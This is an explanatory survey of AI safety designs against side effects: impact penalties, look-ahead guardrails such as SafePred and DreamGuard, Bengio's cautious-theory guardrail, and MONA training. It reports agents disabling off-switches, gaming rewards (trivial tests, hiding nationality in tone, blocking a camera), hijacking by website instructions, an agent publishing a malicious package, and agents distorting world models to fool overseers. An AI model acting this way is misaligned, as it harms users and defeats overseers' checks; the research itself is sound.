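A developer who tells an agent to save money on servers is unlikely to add that it must not delete the tax program. Nobody can list every harm in advance. Developers could instead discourage large changes in general with an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward according to how much its actions change the world.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals:

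$$\text{total reward} = r(s) - \lambda\, d(s, s')$$

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and r(s) is the reward for the task. The baseline s′ is the state used for comparison, usually the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how much the two states differ, and the weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. The agent ignores its impact when λ is zero and does nothing when λ is high enough.

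*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) recommends an upper limit on the task reward. Without one, an agent that makes paperclips could outweigh any penalty by making enough of them.

Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the penalty also depends on a world model. The agent has to estimate s before it acts, and it can never observe s′. They found little research on how penalties behave as the agent's world model changes.

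### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. It needs no forecast of a world without the agent, but it penalises the agent for changes that people make. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating it would make the starting state impossible to restore, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

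The inaction baseline is the predicted course of the world if the agent does nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. To end the deviation, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

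*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, so the agent is penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

| Baseline | What the agent has to predict about a world without its action | Known problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
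| Starting state | Nothing | The agent resists changes made by others |
| Inaction | Everything that would have happened since the start | The agent may undo its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | One step from the present, or more if delayed effects are to count | The agent may not clean up after itself |

An agent that has run for a year needs a year-long forecast to compute the inaction baseline, and no observation can correct that forecast. With the stepwise baseline, each forecast starts from the world the agent observes, so earlier errors don't build up.

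Doing nothing can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it stops acting. That makes a crash the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent could still bring about. In a world without chance events, the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is slightly below 1. If there is no route, it is 0. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all N states:

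$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with n auxiliary goals, which the developer can choose at random. V_i(s) is the most reward that an agent pursuing goal i could expect from state s. In its simplest form, the deviation is

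$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big|V_i(s') - V_i(s)\big|$$

The idea is that an action that makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve will probably make the developer's real goal harder too. The penalty covers gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses, to discourage it from resisting shutdown. If operators are about to shut an agent down, disabling the off-switch increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

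Suppose a server can be on, off with its disk intact, or wiped. The agent can switch it on or off in one step and can wipe it only when it is off. With γ at 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| From | On | Off | Wiped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Off | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wiped | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Switching the server off lowers only the reachability of "on", by 0.1, so its relative reachability penalty is 0.1/3, or 0.03. Wiping the disk of a server that is already off has a penalty of (0.9 + 1)/3, or 0.63. If the auxiliary goals are to reach each of the states, the attainable utility penalties are 0.10 and 0.67. If switching off earns a reward of 1, wiping earns another 0.2 for the saved storage, and λ is 0.5, the agent switches the server off and keeps the disk under either measure.

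The agent can avoid wiping a disk without foreseeing that someone will need the data for next year's tax return. It only has to know that it can't restore a wiped disk, which is much easier to predict than who will miss the data and when. But the penalty is just as large if the disk is empty, so the agent also leaves useless disks alone unless the reward for wiping them outweighs the penalty.

Relative reachability is impractical outside very small worlds because it requires the distance between every pair of states. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Attainable utility preservation requires only one estimate of V for each goal.

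### Effects that arrive late

Even a measure of long-run options can miss a delayed effect. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points. Doing nothing at the first step is worth 249, because an agent with that goal could disable the switch at the second. The measured impact of disabling it at once is therefore only 1 point, even though the agent would have shut down if it had left the switch alone.

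The solution is to compare a rollout in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout. The agent stays on in the first and shuts down in the second, so the penalty is large.

A rollout must be long enough to reach the harm. If an agent switches off a server on 3 March and the invoices fail on 31 March, a rollout in daily steps needs 28 steps. Turner and colleagues used nine steps. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences at all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones. With a discount factor of γ, a permanent loss that begins n steps after the action counts for γⁿ of what it would if it began immediately. If γ is 0.99 and each step is a day, a loss that begins 300 days later counts for about 5%.

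These rollouts simulate the agent doing nothing more, so it doesn't have to predict its own later choices, something agents do badly. If it wipes the disk in April, it receives the penalty for that in April.

The same assumption causes a different failure. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) describes an agent that has to open a front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, the server agent would have no reason to turn the machine back on before the invoices are due.

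The paper therefore recommends returning to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. It also replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. Lindner and colleagues object that no existing baseline encourages an agent to close the door without also encouraging it to put the vase back on the belt. Developers can remove the incentive to put the vase back by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but that gives it a reason to resist being switched off.

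### Tests in small worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues scored the behaviour they wanted as 1 and the unsafe behaviour as 0. In a world where the shortest route pushes a box into a corner it can't be moved out of, an agent with no penalty scored 0, while relative reachability and attainable utility both raised the score to nearly 1. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but adding either penalty with the starting state as the baseline lowered the score to 0.

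Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds with at most 20 steps each. Agents using the stepwise baseline and nine-step rollouts avoided harm in all five. An agent without rollouts disabled the off-switch. In one gridworld, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect, which supports the idea that very different goals depend on the same options.

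In both studies, agents that needed to forecast what would happen if they did nothing had a perfect model for this. The experiments are good evidence about what the formulas reward, but they don't test how well the penalties work when forecasts are wrong.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread. It concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. The agent had no world model and learned from experience how much each action changed its ability to achieve a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. The paper measured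 side effects as the damage to green cells, compared with how those cells would have developed without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent with no penalty | Reward, compared with the same agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
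| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These are substantial reductions, though the researchers measured them on the same levels the agents had trained on. A cruder penalty, for any change from the starting state, did better on side effects in two of the tasks without random events. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent with attainable utility preservation became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

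*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents. It replaces the values V with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. It also adjusts λ as losses occur. An overseer can score an action without calculating its long-run value, but the score reflects only the harm the overseer can recognise.

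Side effects remain common in current agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often caused harmful ones. In one case, an agent used up all of a computer's storage to continue its task, which could have crashed the system.

### When every action changes the weather

Most actions in a gridworld leave most of the world unchanged, but almost any action in the real world eventually changes the exact course of the weather. A penalty on differences between states therefore punishes all real-world actions about equally. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will either do nothing or, if the developer lowers the penalty weight λ enough to let it act, have too little reason to avoid real harm.

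Suppose the penalty counts how many of 1,001 yes-or-no facts differ from the baseline. One is whether the company loses its tax program, and the other 1,000 are about next year's weather, such as whether it hails in Oslo on 9 June. Each weather fact has a base rate of 10%. After enough time, the weather with the action and the weather without it are like two independent draws, so they differ on each fact with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. That makes 180 weather differences on average.

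The company will keep its program if the agent does nothing. The chance of losing it is 1% if the agent switches the server off and keeps the disk, and 60% if it also wipes the disk. The expected deviations are therefore 180.01 and 180.60. With rewards of 1 and 1.2 as before, the totals are:

| λ | Do nothing | Switch off, keep the disk | Switch off, wipe the disk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | −89.0 | −89.1 |
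| 0.01 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.02 |

No value of λ makes keeping the disk the best choice. The penalty outweighs the extra 0.2 for wiping it only if λ is above 0.34, and at that value the weather alone subtracts 61 points.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that such an agent may have little reason to avoid large changes. If the weather will be completely different whatever the agent does, causing a hurricane on purpose adds almost nothing to the penalty. He also warned that an agent with a simple world model might predict few effects and behave well in training, then later learn that everything it does affects everything else. Or the agent might take control of the weather so that its later actions would no longer disturb it.

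Ordinary actions, such as moving about, set off chaos. Lindner and colleagues note that chaos would be a minor problem if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, set it off, since an agent can do most jobs without them.

Measuring lost options instead of changed states solves part of the problem, but not when relative reachability is computed over exact states. Once an action has changed the weather, the agent can no longer reach any of the exact states it could have reached otherwise, so every action gets about the same penalty. A contributor to a 2019 online discussion, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, is more hopeful about attainable utility, because breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve goals that involve vases, whatever the weather. But random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, so someone has to choose goals that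 reflect what people care about. The discussion also quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who thinks it is hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful.

### Measuring impact on the agent's beliefs

The main reply to the weather problem is to compare forecasts instead of outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein still count the breakfast's impact as low, because beforehand the AI would have given Alice the same chance of winning with either menu.

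An earlier post by Armstrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, explains why the order of the calculation matters. An agent can forecast the world with and without its action and then compare the two forecasts, or it can forecast how different the two worlds will be. If the action will move next year's hurricanes but nobody can tell where, the first method gives a difference near zero and the second gives a large one.

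For the server, the two methods give:

| Measure | Switch off, keep the disk | Switch off, wipe the disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected difference between outcomes | 180.01 | 180.60 |
| Difference between forecasts | 0.01 | 0.60 |

What happens to the server doesn't change the probability of any of the 1,000 weather facts, such as the 10% chance of hail in Oslo on 9 June, so the second row excludes them all. With λ at 0.5, the agent now earns 0.995 for keeping the disk and 0.90 for wiping it. Keeping the disk is the best choice for any λ between about 0.34 and 100.

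Armstrong and Levinstein propose that the agent estimate how much switching it on would change the probable values of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure the quantities themselves. They hope that the agent could not gain great power without changing some of these probabilities. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to beliefs by comparing the expected value of each auxiliary goal before and after an action.

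A belief-based penalty can deter only the harms that the agent has some ability to foresee, because effects it can't predict, like the weather, cancel out. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the helpful side of this cancelling in a footnote, where they say that an agent's limits bring the two probabilities closer together. Suppose the server agent doesn't know what is on the disk, only that 5% of wipes destroy something a company needs, compared with 1% of shutdowns that keep the disk. The penalty then favours keeping the disk only if λ is above 5. If the agent has never learned that wiping a disk can destroy a program, its two forecasts are equal, and no value of λ will make the penalty favour keeping the disk.

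### What a better forecaster changes

A more capable forecaster foresees more harm, but also more of its action's other effects. A perfect forecaster would give every weather fact a probability of 0 or 1, and about 180 of the 1,000 would change with its action. The difference between forecasts would then equal the difference between outcomes, and the agent would again do nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect the inaction problem to worsen as agents predict in more detail. They don't recommend limiting that ability, because agents need it to avoid side effects.

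For the weather, this worry is largely theoretical. Extra precision extends forecasts of a chaotic system so little that no agent could work out how switching off a server would affect next June's hail. The worry matters more for effects that are predictable but unimportant. Naiff and Goel recount an example in which an AI calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance and that the planets' orbits will shift within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. An agent with a long skill horizon therefore needs a better account of which effects matter than an agent with a short one.

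The other worry is that a capable agent could cause harm through chains of events its overseers can't follow. If the agent calculates the penalty from its own beliefs, it has to count any harm it foresees, including harm it plans. But the overseers can't check the calculation, and Naiff and Goel point out that the agent would benefit from changing its world model so that its plans look harmless.

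Overseers could calculate the penalty with a simpler model that they understand, but the agent could then do harm that this model leaves out. If the overseers' model gives a 2% chance of losing the tax program whether or not the agent wipes the disk, wiping it adds nothing to the penalty, even if the agent puts the chance at 60%. The contributor to the 2019 discussion suggests limiting the agent's ability to predict effects, and accepts that this would make the agent less useful. This limit would also make the agent cause more harm by accident.

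Chaos limits how elaborate such chains can be. AI Impacts considers a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes its operator's tone of voice with the next person, which leads through a long series of events to factories that kill everyone. No intelligence could predict each link well enough to plan this. The argument is strong against a plan that the AI starts and then leaves alone, but much weaker if the chain is short or the agent can watch events and correct them along the way. An agent that can foresee what a change to a company's accounts will do next month is therefore still a risk to an overseer who can't.

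### When unknown effects cancel

A belief-based penalty treats effects that the agent can't predict as if they cancelled out. Moral philosophers have studied whether people may do the same, because even a small delay can change who is conceived and so who lives centuries later. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about such effects.

In simple cluelessness, an agent has no more reason to expect a given distant effect from one action than from the other. Switching off a server might lead to a hurricane, but leaving it on might do so just as easily. Greaves argues that the agent can reasonably treat these possibilities as cancelling out.

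In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect large effects in each direction, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Suppose an agent is considering moving all of a company's records to a single supplier. The supplier's engineers are better, which might lower the chance of losing records over the next ten years by 20 percentage points. But a single failure would destroy all the records, which might raise the chance by 20 points. An agent that gives the two arguments equal weight will forecast no change and receive no penalty, but with weights of 70% and 30% it would forecast a change of 8 points.

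A developer could build this distinction into the penalty by having the agent measure the size of the difference under each of several plausible world models, then average those sizes. The move to a single supplier would then have a deviation of 0.20. The effects on the weather would still cancel out, since no plausible model predicts whether the server would lead to more hail or less. The drawback of this stricter penalty is that informed people disagree about the long-run effects of most important decisions, so if λ is high, the agent will again do nothing in many of the cases where its help would be most valuable.

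## Safety checks that predict an action's consequences before allowing it

A look-ahead guardrail checks each action just before the agent carries it out. Developers can therefore add one to an agent they didn't train, unlike an impact penalty, which changes the reward an agent learns from. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent is allowed to install it, a separate predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the security flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new flaw.

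### From proposal to decision

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. When the agent proposes an action, a language model serving as the world model receives the action, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, a description of the screen, and a list of safety rules. It predicts in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether the action could do something irreversible. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation of the danger, revises its plan and proposes another action.

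Chen and colleagues observed an agent that changed the computer's system-wide version of Python while setting up a project. The project could then run, so a check on the immediate effect would probably have approved the change. But other programs needed the old version, and the repair could require reinstalling the operating system. SafePred tries to catch such effects with one broad prediction about the rest of the task. It doesn't use a rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider rollouts unreliable on a changing screen.

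*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the agent's work and predicts how the proposed action will change it. From this prediction, it computes one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and then create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. DreamGuard can stop an action but doesn't suggest a safer one.

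### Safety, completed tasks and cost

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent. In the WASP benchmark, websites contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. OS-Harm includes similar attacks, as well as tasks in which the agent may cause harm on its own. HarmonyGuard, one of the comparison methods, checks actions against rules without predicting their later effects.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: kept the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: kept the rules | WASP: completed the task |
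| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety instructions only | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

With SafePred, the agent took about three times as long as without a guardrail and processed nearly twice as much text. HarmonyGuard was just as slow. SafePred's rules came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it had a good description of what counted as unsafe in the tests. It would lack this advantage in most companies.

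SafePred did much worse when Lin and colleagues tested it against DreamGuard on four other benchmarks. The table gives the share of unsafe runs in which each guardrail intervened, and the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
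| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

On the SafetyDrift benchmark, SafePred flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones. The comparison may be unfair to SafePred, because it was designed for computer screens and DreamGuard's designers ran the test. DreamGuard had also trained on other SafetyDrift runs, and it raised false alarms more often on the three benchmarks it had not trained on. But DreamGuard is much faster, taking about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred.

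Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent and simulated tools. Without a guardrail, the agent had a safety rate of 19% on 48 unsafe cases and was useful in 94% of 52 harmless ones. With DreamGuard, the figures were 73% and 90%. With TS-Guard, which they class as mainly reactive, the figures were 67% and 90%, so DreamGuard did better by three of the 48 unsafe cases.

The best evidence that prediction itself helps comes from a version of DreamGuard that scored the current state instead of the predicted next one. On ASSE-Security, this version caught 76.1% of unsafe runs, almost as many as the original DreamGuard, but its false alarm rate was 25.4%, compared with 9.8% for the original.

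### What counted as long-term risk

SafePred uses "long-term risk" to describe a type of task, not a length of time. Chen and colleagues selected 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks, using criteria such as whether an action makes later problems harder to detect or leaves people less able to review the agent's work. One task involves changing file permissions, and another involves sending secret access keys for online services. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken a rule during the task.

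Without a guardrail, the agent broke the rules in only 3 of the 44 long-term tasks. It broke no rules with either SafePred or safety instructions alone, but with the instructions alone it completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of the long-term tasks with SafePred, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks. The paper's other results imply that it completed 11 of the 44, one more than without a guardrail.

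DreamGuard's horizon is measured in steps. Its training labels gave the full risk value to the hazardous step and the step before it, about half that value two steps before, a quarter three steps before, and zero any earlier. On SafetyDrift, it intervened an average of 3.63 steps before the hazardous action, so some warnings must have come at steps that would have been labelled zero risk in training. DreamGuard may have recognised early signs of danger, or it may have learned which kinds of task tend to go wrong. The reported percentages imply only 27 unsafe runs. The early-warning figures for several rival methods are impossible with 27 runs but fit 31, so the comparison of warning times is doubtful. Runs in the live test had at most six steps.

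Neither study followed any consequences after the task ended. If an agent wiped a disk against the rules, these tests could record the violation immediately, but they could not show whether a guardrail predicts that the company will need the deleted tax program a year later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks do not include delayed and cumulative harms.

### When harmful actions are rare

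About half the cases in DreamGuard's live test were unsafe, but a working agent probably takes harmful actions much less often. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in a test on WASP, so a 5% false alarm rate is realistic. If errors were independent, a check with a 4.5% rate would interrupt 60% of safe 20-step tasks at least once. DreamGuard's false alarm rates are for whole runs, not single actions. If 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe, about 2.5% of the runs it flagged would be unsafe based on its SafetyDrift results, and 0.3% based on its AgentDojo results.

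Even so, stopping every flagged action can be worthwhile. In the example, doing so prevents 90 harms but causes 4,995 needless stops, so it is worthwhile if a harm is more than about 56 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop means paying $600 to leave a server on for a year, and the harm is the loss of a $60,000 tax program, the harm costs 100 times as much as the stop.

Predictions weaken as the horizon grows, so the check becomes worse at telling safe actions from harmful ones. Suppose the check gives each action a risk score and flags those above a threshold, which is always set so that it flags 5% of safe actions. Suppose also that the scores of safe and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows what happens as the curves move closer together.

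| Distance between the curves | Harmful actions caught | Flags that are right | Cost ratio at which stopping pays off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the example | 90% | 1.8% | 56 |
| Half as far | 43% | 0.8% | 117 |
| A quarter as far | 18% | 0.4% | 277 |
| No distance | 5% | 0.1% | 999 |

At half the original distance, stopping every flagged server shutdown is no longer worthwhile. With a lower threshold, the check could still catch 90% of harmful actions, but it would also flag 43% of safe ones. In the last row, the check has reached its skill horizon, and the actions it flags are no more dangerous than the rest.

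### Giving weight to cautious theories

A guardrail that relies on a single world model will miss any danger that the model misses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes considering many possible theories of how the world works. One of these theories is assumed to be right, but it is not known which. An action could be dangerous even if most of the theories predict that it is safe, because the right theory may be in the minority. But if even the most pessimistic theory predicts that an action is safe enough, so does the right one.

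To avoid blocking actions because of far-fetched theories, the guardrail gives each theory a probability and updates it as data come in. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the theory in place n if

$$P_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P_m$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how improbable a theory can be and still count. The guardrail then uses the highest risk of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Suppose it has three theories about a disk that an agent wants to wipe:

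| Theory | Probability | Risk of harm from wiping the disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody needs the data | 70% | 0.1% |
| Somebody needs them, but there is probably a copy | 25% | 2% |
| The disk holds the only copy of a program | 5% | 60% |

If α is 0.1, the guardrail drops the third theory and estimates the risk at 2%. If α is 0.04, it keeps that theory and estimates the risk at 60%. Averaging the estimates from all three theories, weighted by the theories' probabilities, would give 3.6%.

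Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate will never be below the true risk if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability. If that initial probability was 10%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.005. If it was one in a million, α must be below one in twenty million, and the guardrail has to account for very improbable disasters.

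The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and started with some probability. If no theory connects the disk with the tax return, the estimate can be far too low. The proof also treats harm as a yes-or-no event that someone has specified. The specification can be in ordinary language, in which case its possible readings are counted among the theories. The mathematics doesn't limit how far ahead a guardrail can look, but data probably rule out fewer theories about next year than about the next minute. A guardrail that looks a year ahead is therefore more likely to find a plausible theory under which an action is disastrous, and to block it.

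Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but kept rewards low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories. Explosions came immediately after the choice that caused them, so the game did not test foresight over several steps.

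The paper lists further problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to compute the probabilities efficiently and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

### From the theorem to a working guardrail

Yoshua Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops a predictor called Scientist AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany.

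In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the risk that a predictor might distort its forecasts to bring about some outcome. Their training method rewards the predictor for matching the evidence and never for what happens after it answers. For a dangerous plan to pass the check, the predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. They argue that training is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident.

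The 2024 guardrail limits the total risk of harm after an action. The newer one compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the output if releasing it would raise the odds too much. For example, if an action raises the risk of losing a program from 1% to 60%, the odds rise about 150-fold. This comparison assumes that withholding the output is safe, which may not be true when a server is already failing.

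The safety argument leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Those mistakes help determine a forecaster's skill horizon, so even if the argument is right, the guardrail may not forecast any further ahead. The paper also doesn't test a working system. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of such a guardrail on agents.

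### Whether danger is easier to recognise than to predict

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a guardrail that only has to judge whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm. This can be much easier than predicting everything that will follow. In one of SafePred's tests, the agent was about to write a password into a command. The guardrail only had to predict that the password could end up in logs or saved code, not who would find it or when. After the guardrail's warning, the agent waited for a person to enter the password instead.

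When the danger of an action depends on facts the guardrail doesn't have, predicting the harm is no easier than ordinary forecasting. To predict whether wiping a disk will leave a company without its tax program, the guardrail needs information about what is on the disk and whether there is another copy. Wang and colleagues warn that a world model can contain everything an agent needs for its task and still leave out facts that matter for safety. A model that predicts server bills accurately may contain nothing about the files on the servers.

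Guardrails also have theoretical limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. The proof doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program but also blocks some safe ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a separate filter can't reliably block all harmful requests to a more powerful AI. It also questions why anyone would use an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be just as intelligent. One reason is that a predictor only makes forecasts, so a company would still need something else to manage its servers. But Bengio also hopes to build safe agents on top of the predictor, and these could eventually make the untrusted agent unnecessary.

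A guardrail may be most useful when an agent recognises a danger and goes ahead anyway, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package. The agent reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and a guardrail that accepted this reasoning could have made the same mistake. But separate copies of the model judged the same evidence much better, so an independent check might have stopped the attack without predicting any further ahead than the agent did.

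## Safety designs that need less foresight

Impact penalties and look-ahead guardrails can only prevent harm that a person or a model forecasts before the agent acts. Other designs depend less on that forecast and rely instead on an overseer's approval, the example of people with a good record, the chance to undo a mistake, or a running count of past harm.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn the most reward. The agent learns from the total reward over a task, so it can learn to take a step now that earns reward only much later. Suppose the server agent earns reward for a low bill and loses some for every fault in the log. It may learn to switch off the log first and the servers afterwards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking,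 because the agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want.

Their training method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", teaches the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next, and rewards at later steps don't count. Switching off the log therefore earns only the overseer's approval, and an overseer who sees no use in switching it off gives none, even without realising that it is half of a trick.

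The agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer approves of each step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the goal is agents whose long-term plans follow strategies people can predict.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program, and it earned reward when the program passed those tests. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned more reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse on tests the researchers had held back.

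In another setting, Gemini had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always gave the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions, and its score was about the best possible without that information.

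The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the project's released data that an ordinary agent used such tricks 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

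### The overseer's share of the work

MONA moves the job of long-range forecasting from the agent to the overseer. In Camera Dropbox, the overseer was a formula that calculated exactly how useful each move would be to an honest agent. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to it, agents had to optimise over more steps to do the task reliably, which made them more likely to learn to block the camera. Even with large errors, some optimisation horizons still gave good results without camera blocking.

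Heath replaced the formula with an overseer that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never used the trick, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The result is hard to interpret because Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, while the original researchers trained theirs for about a million, and an agent with so little skill has few opportunities to use the trick.

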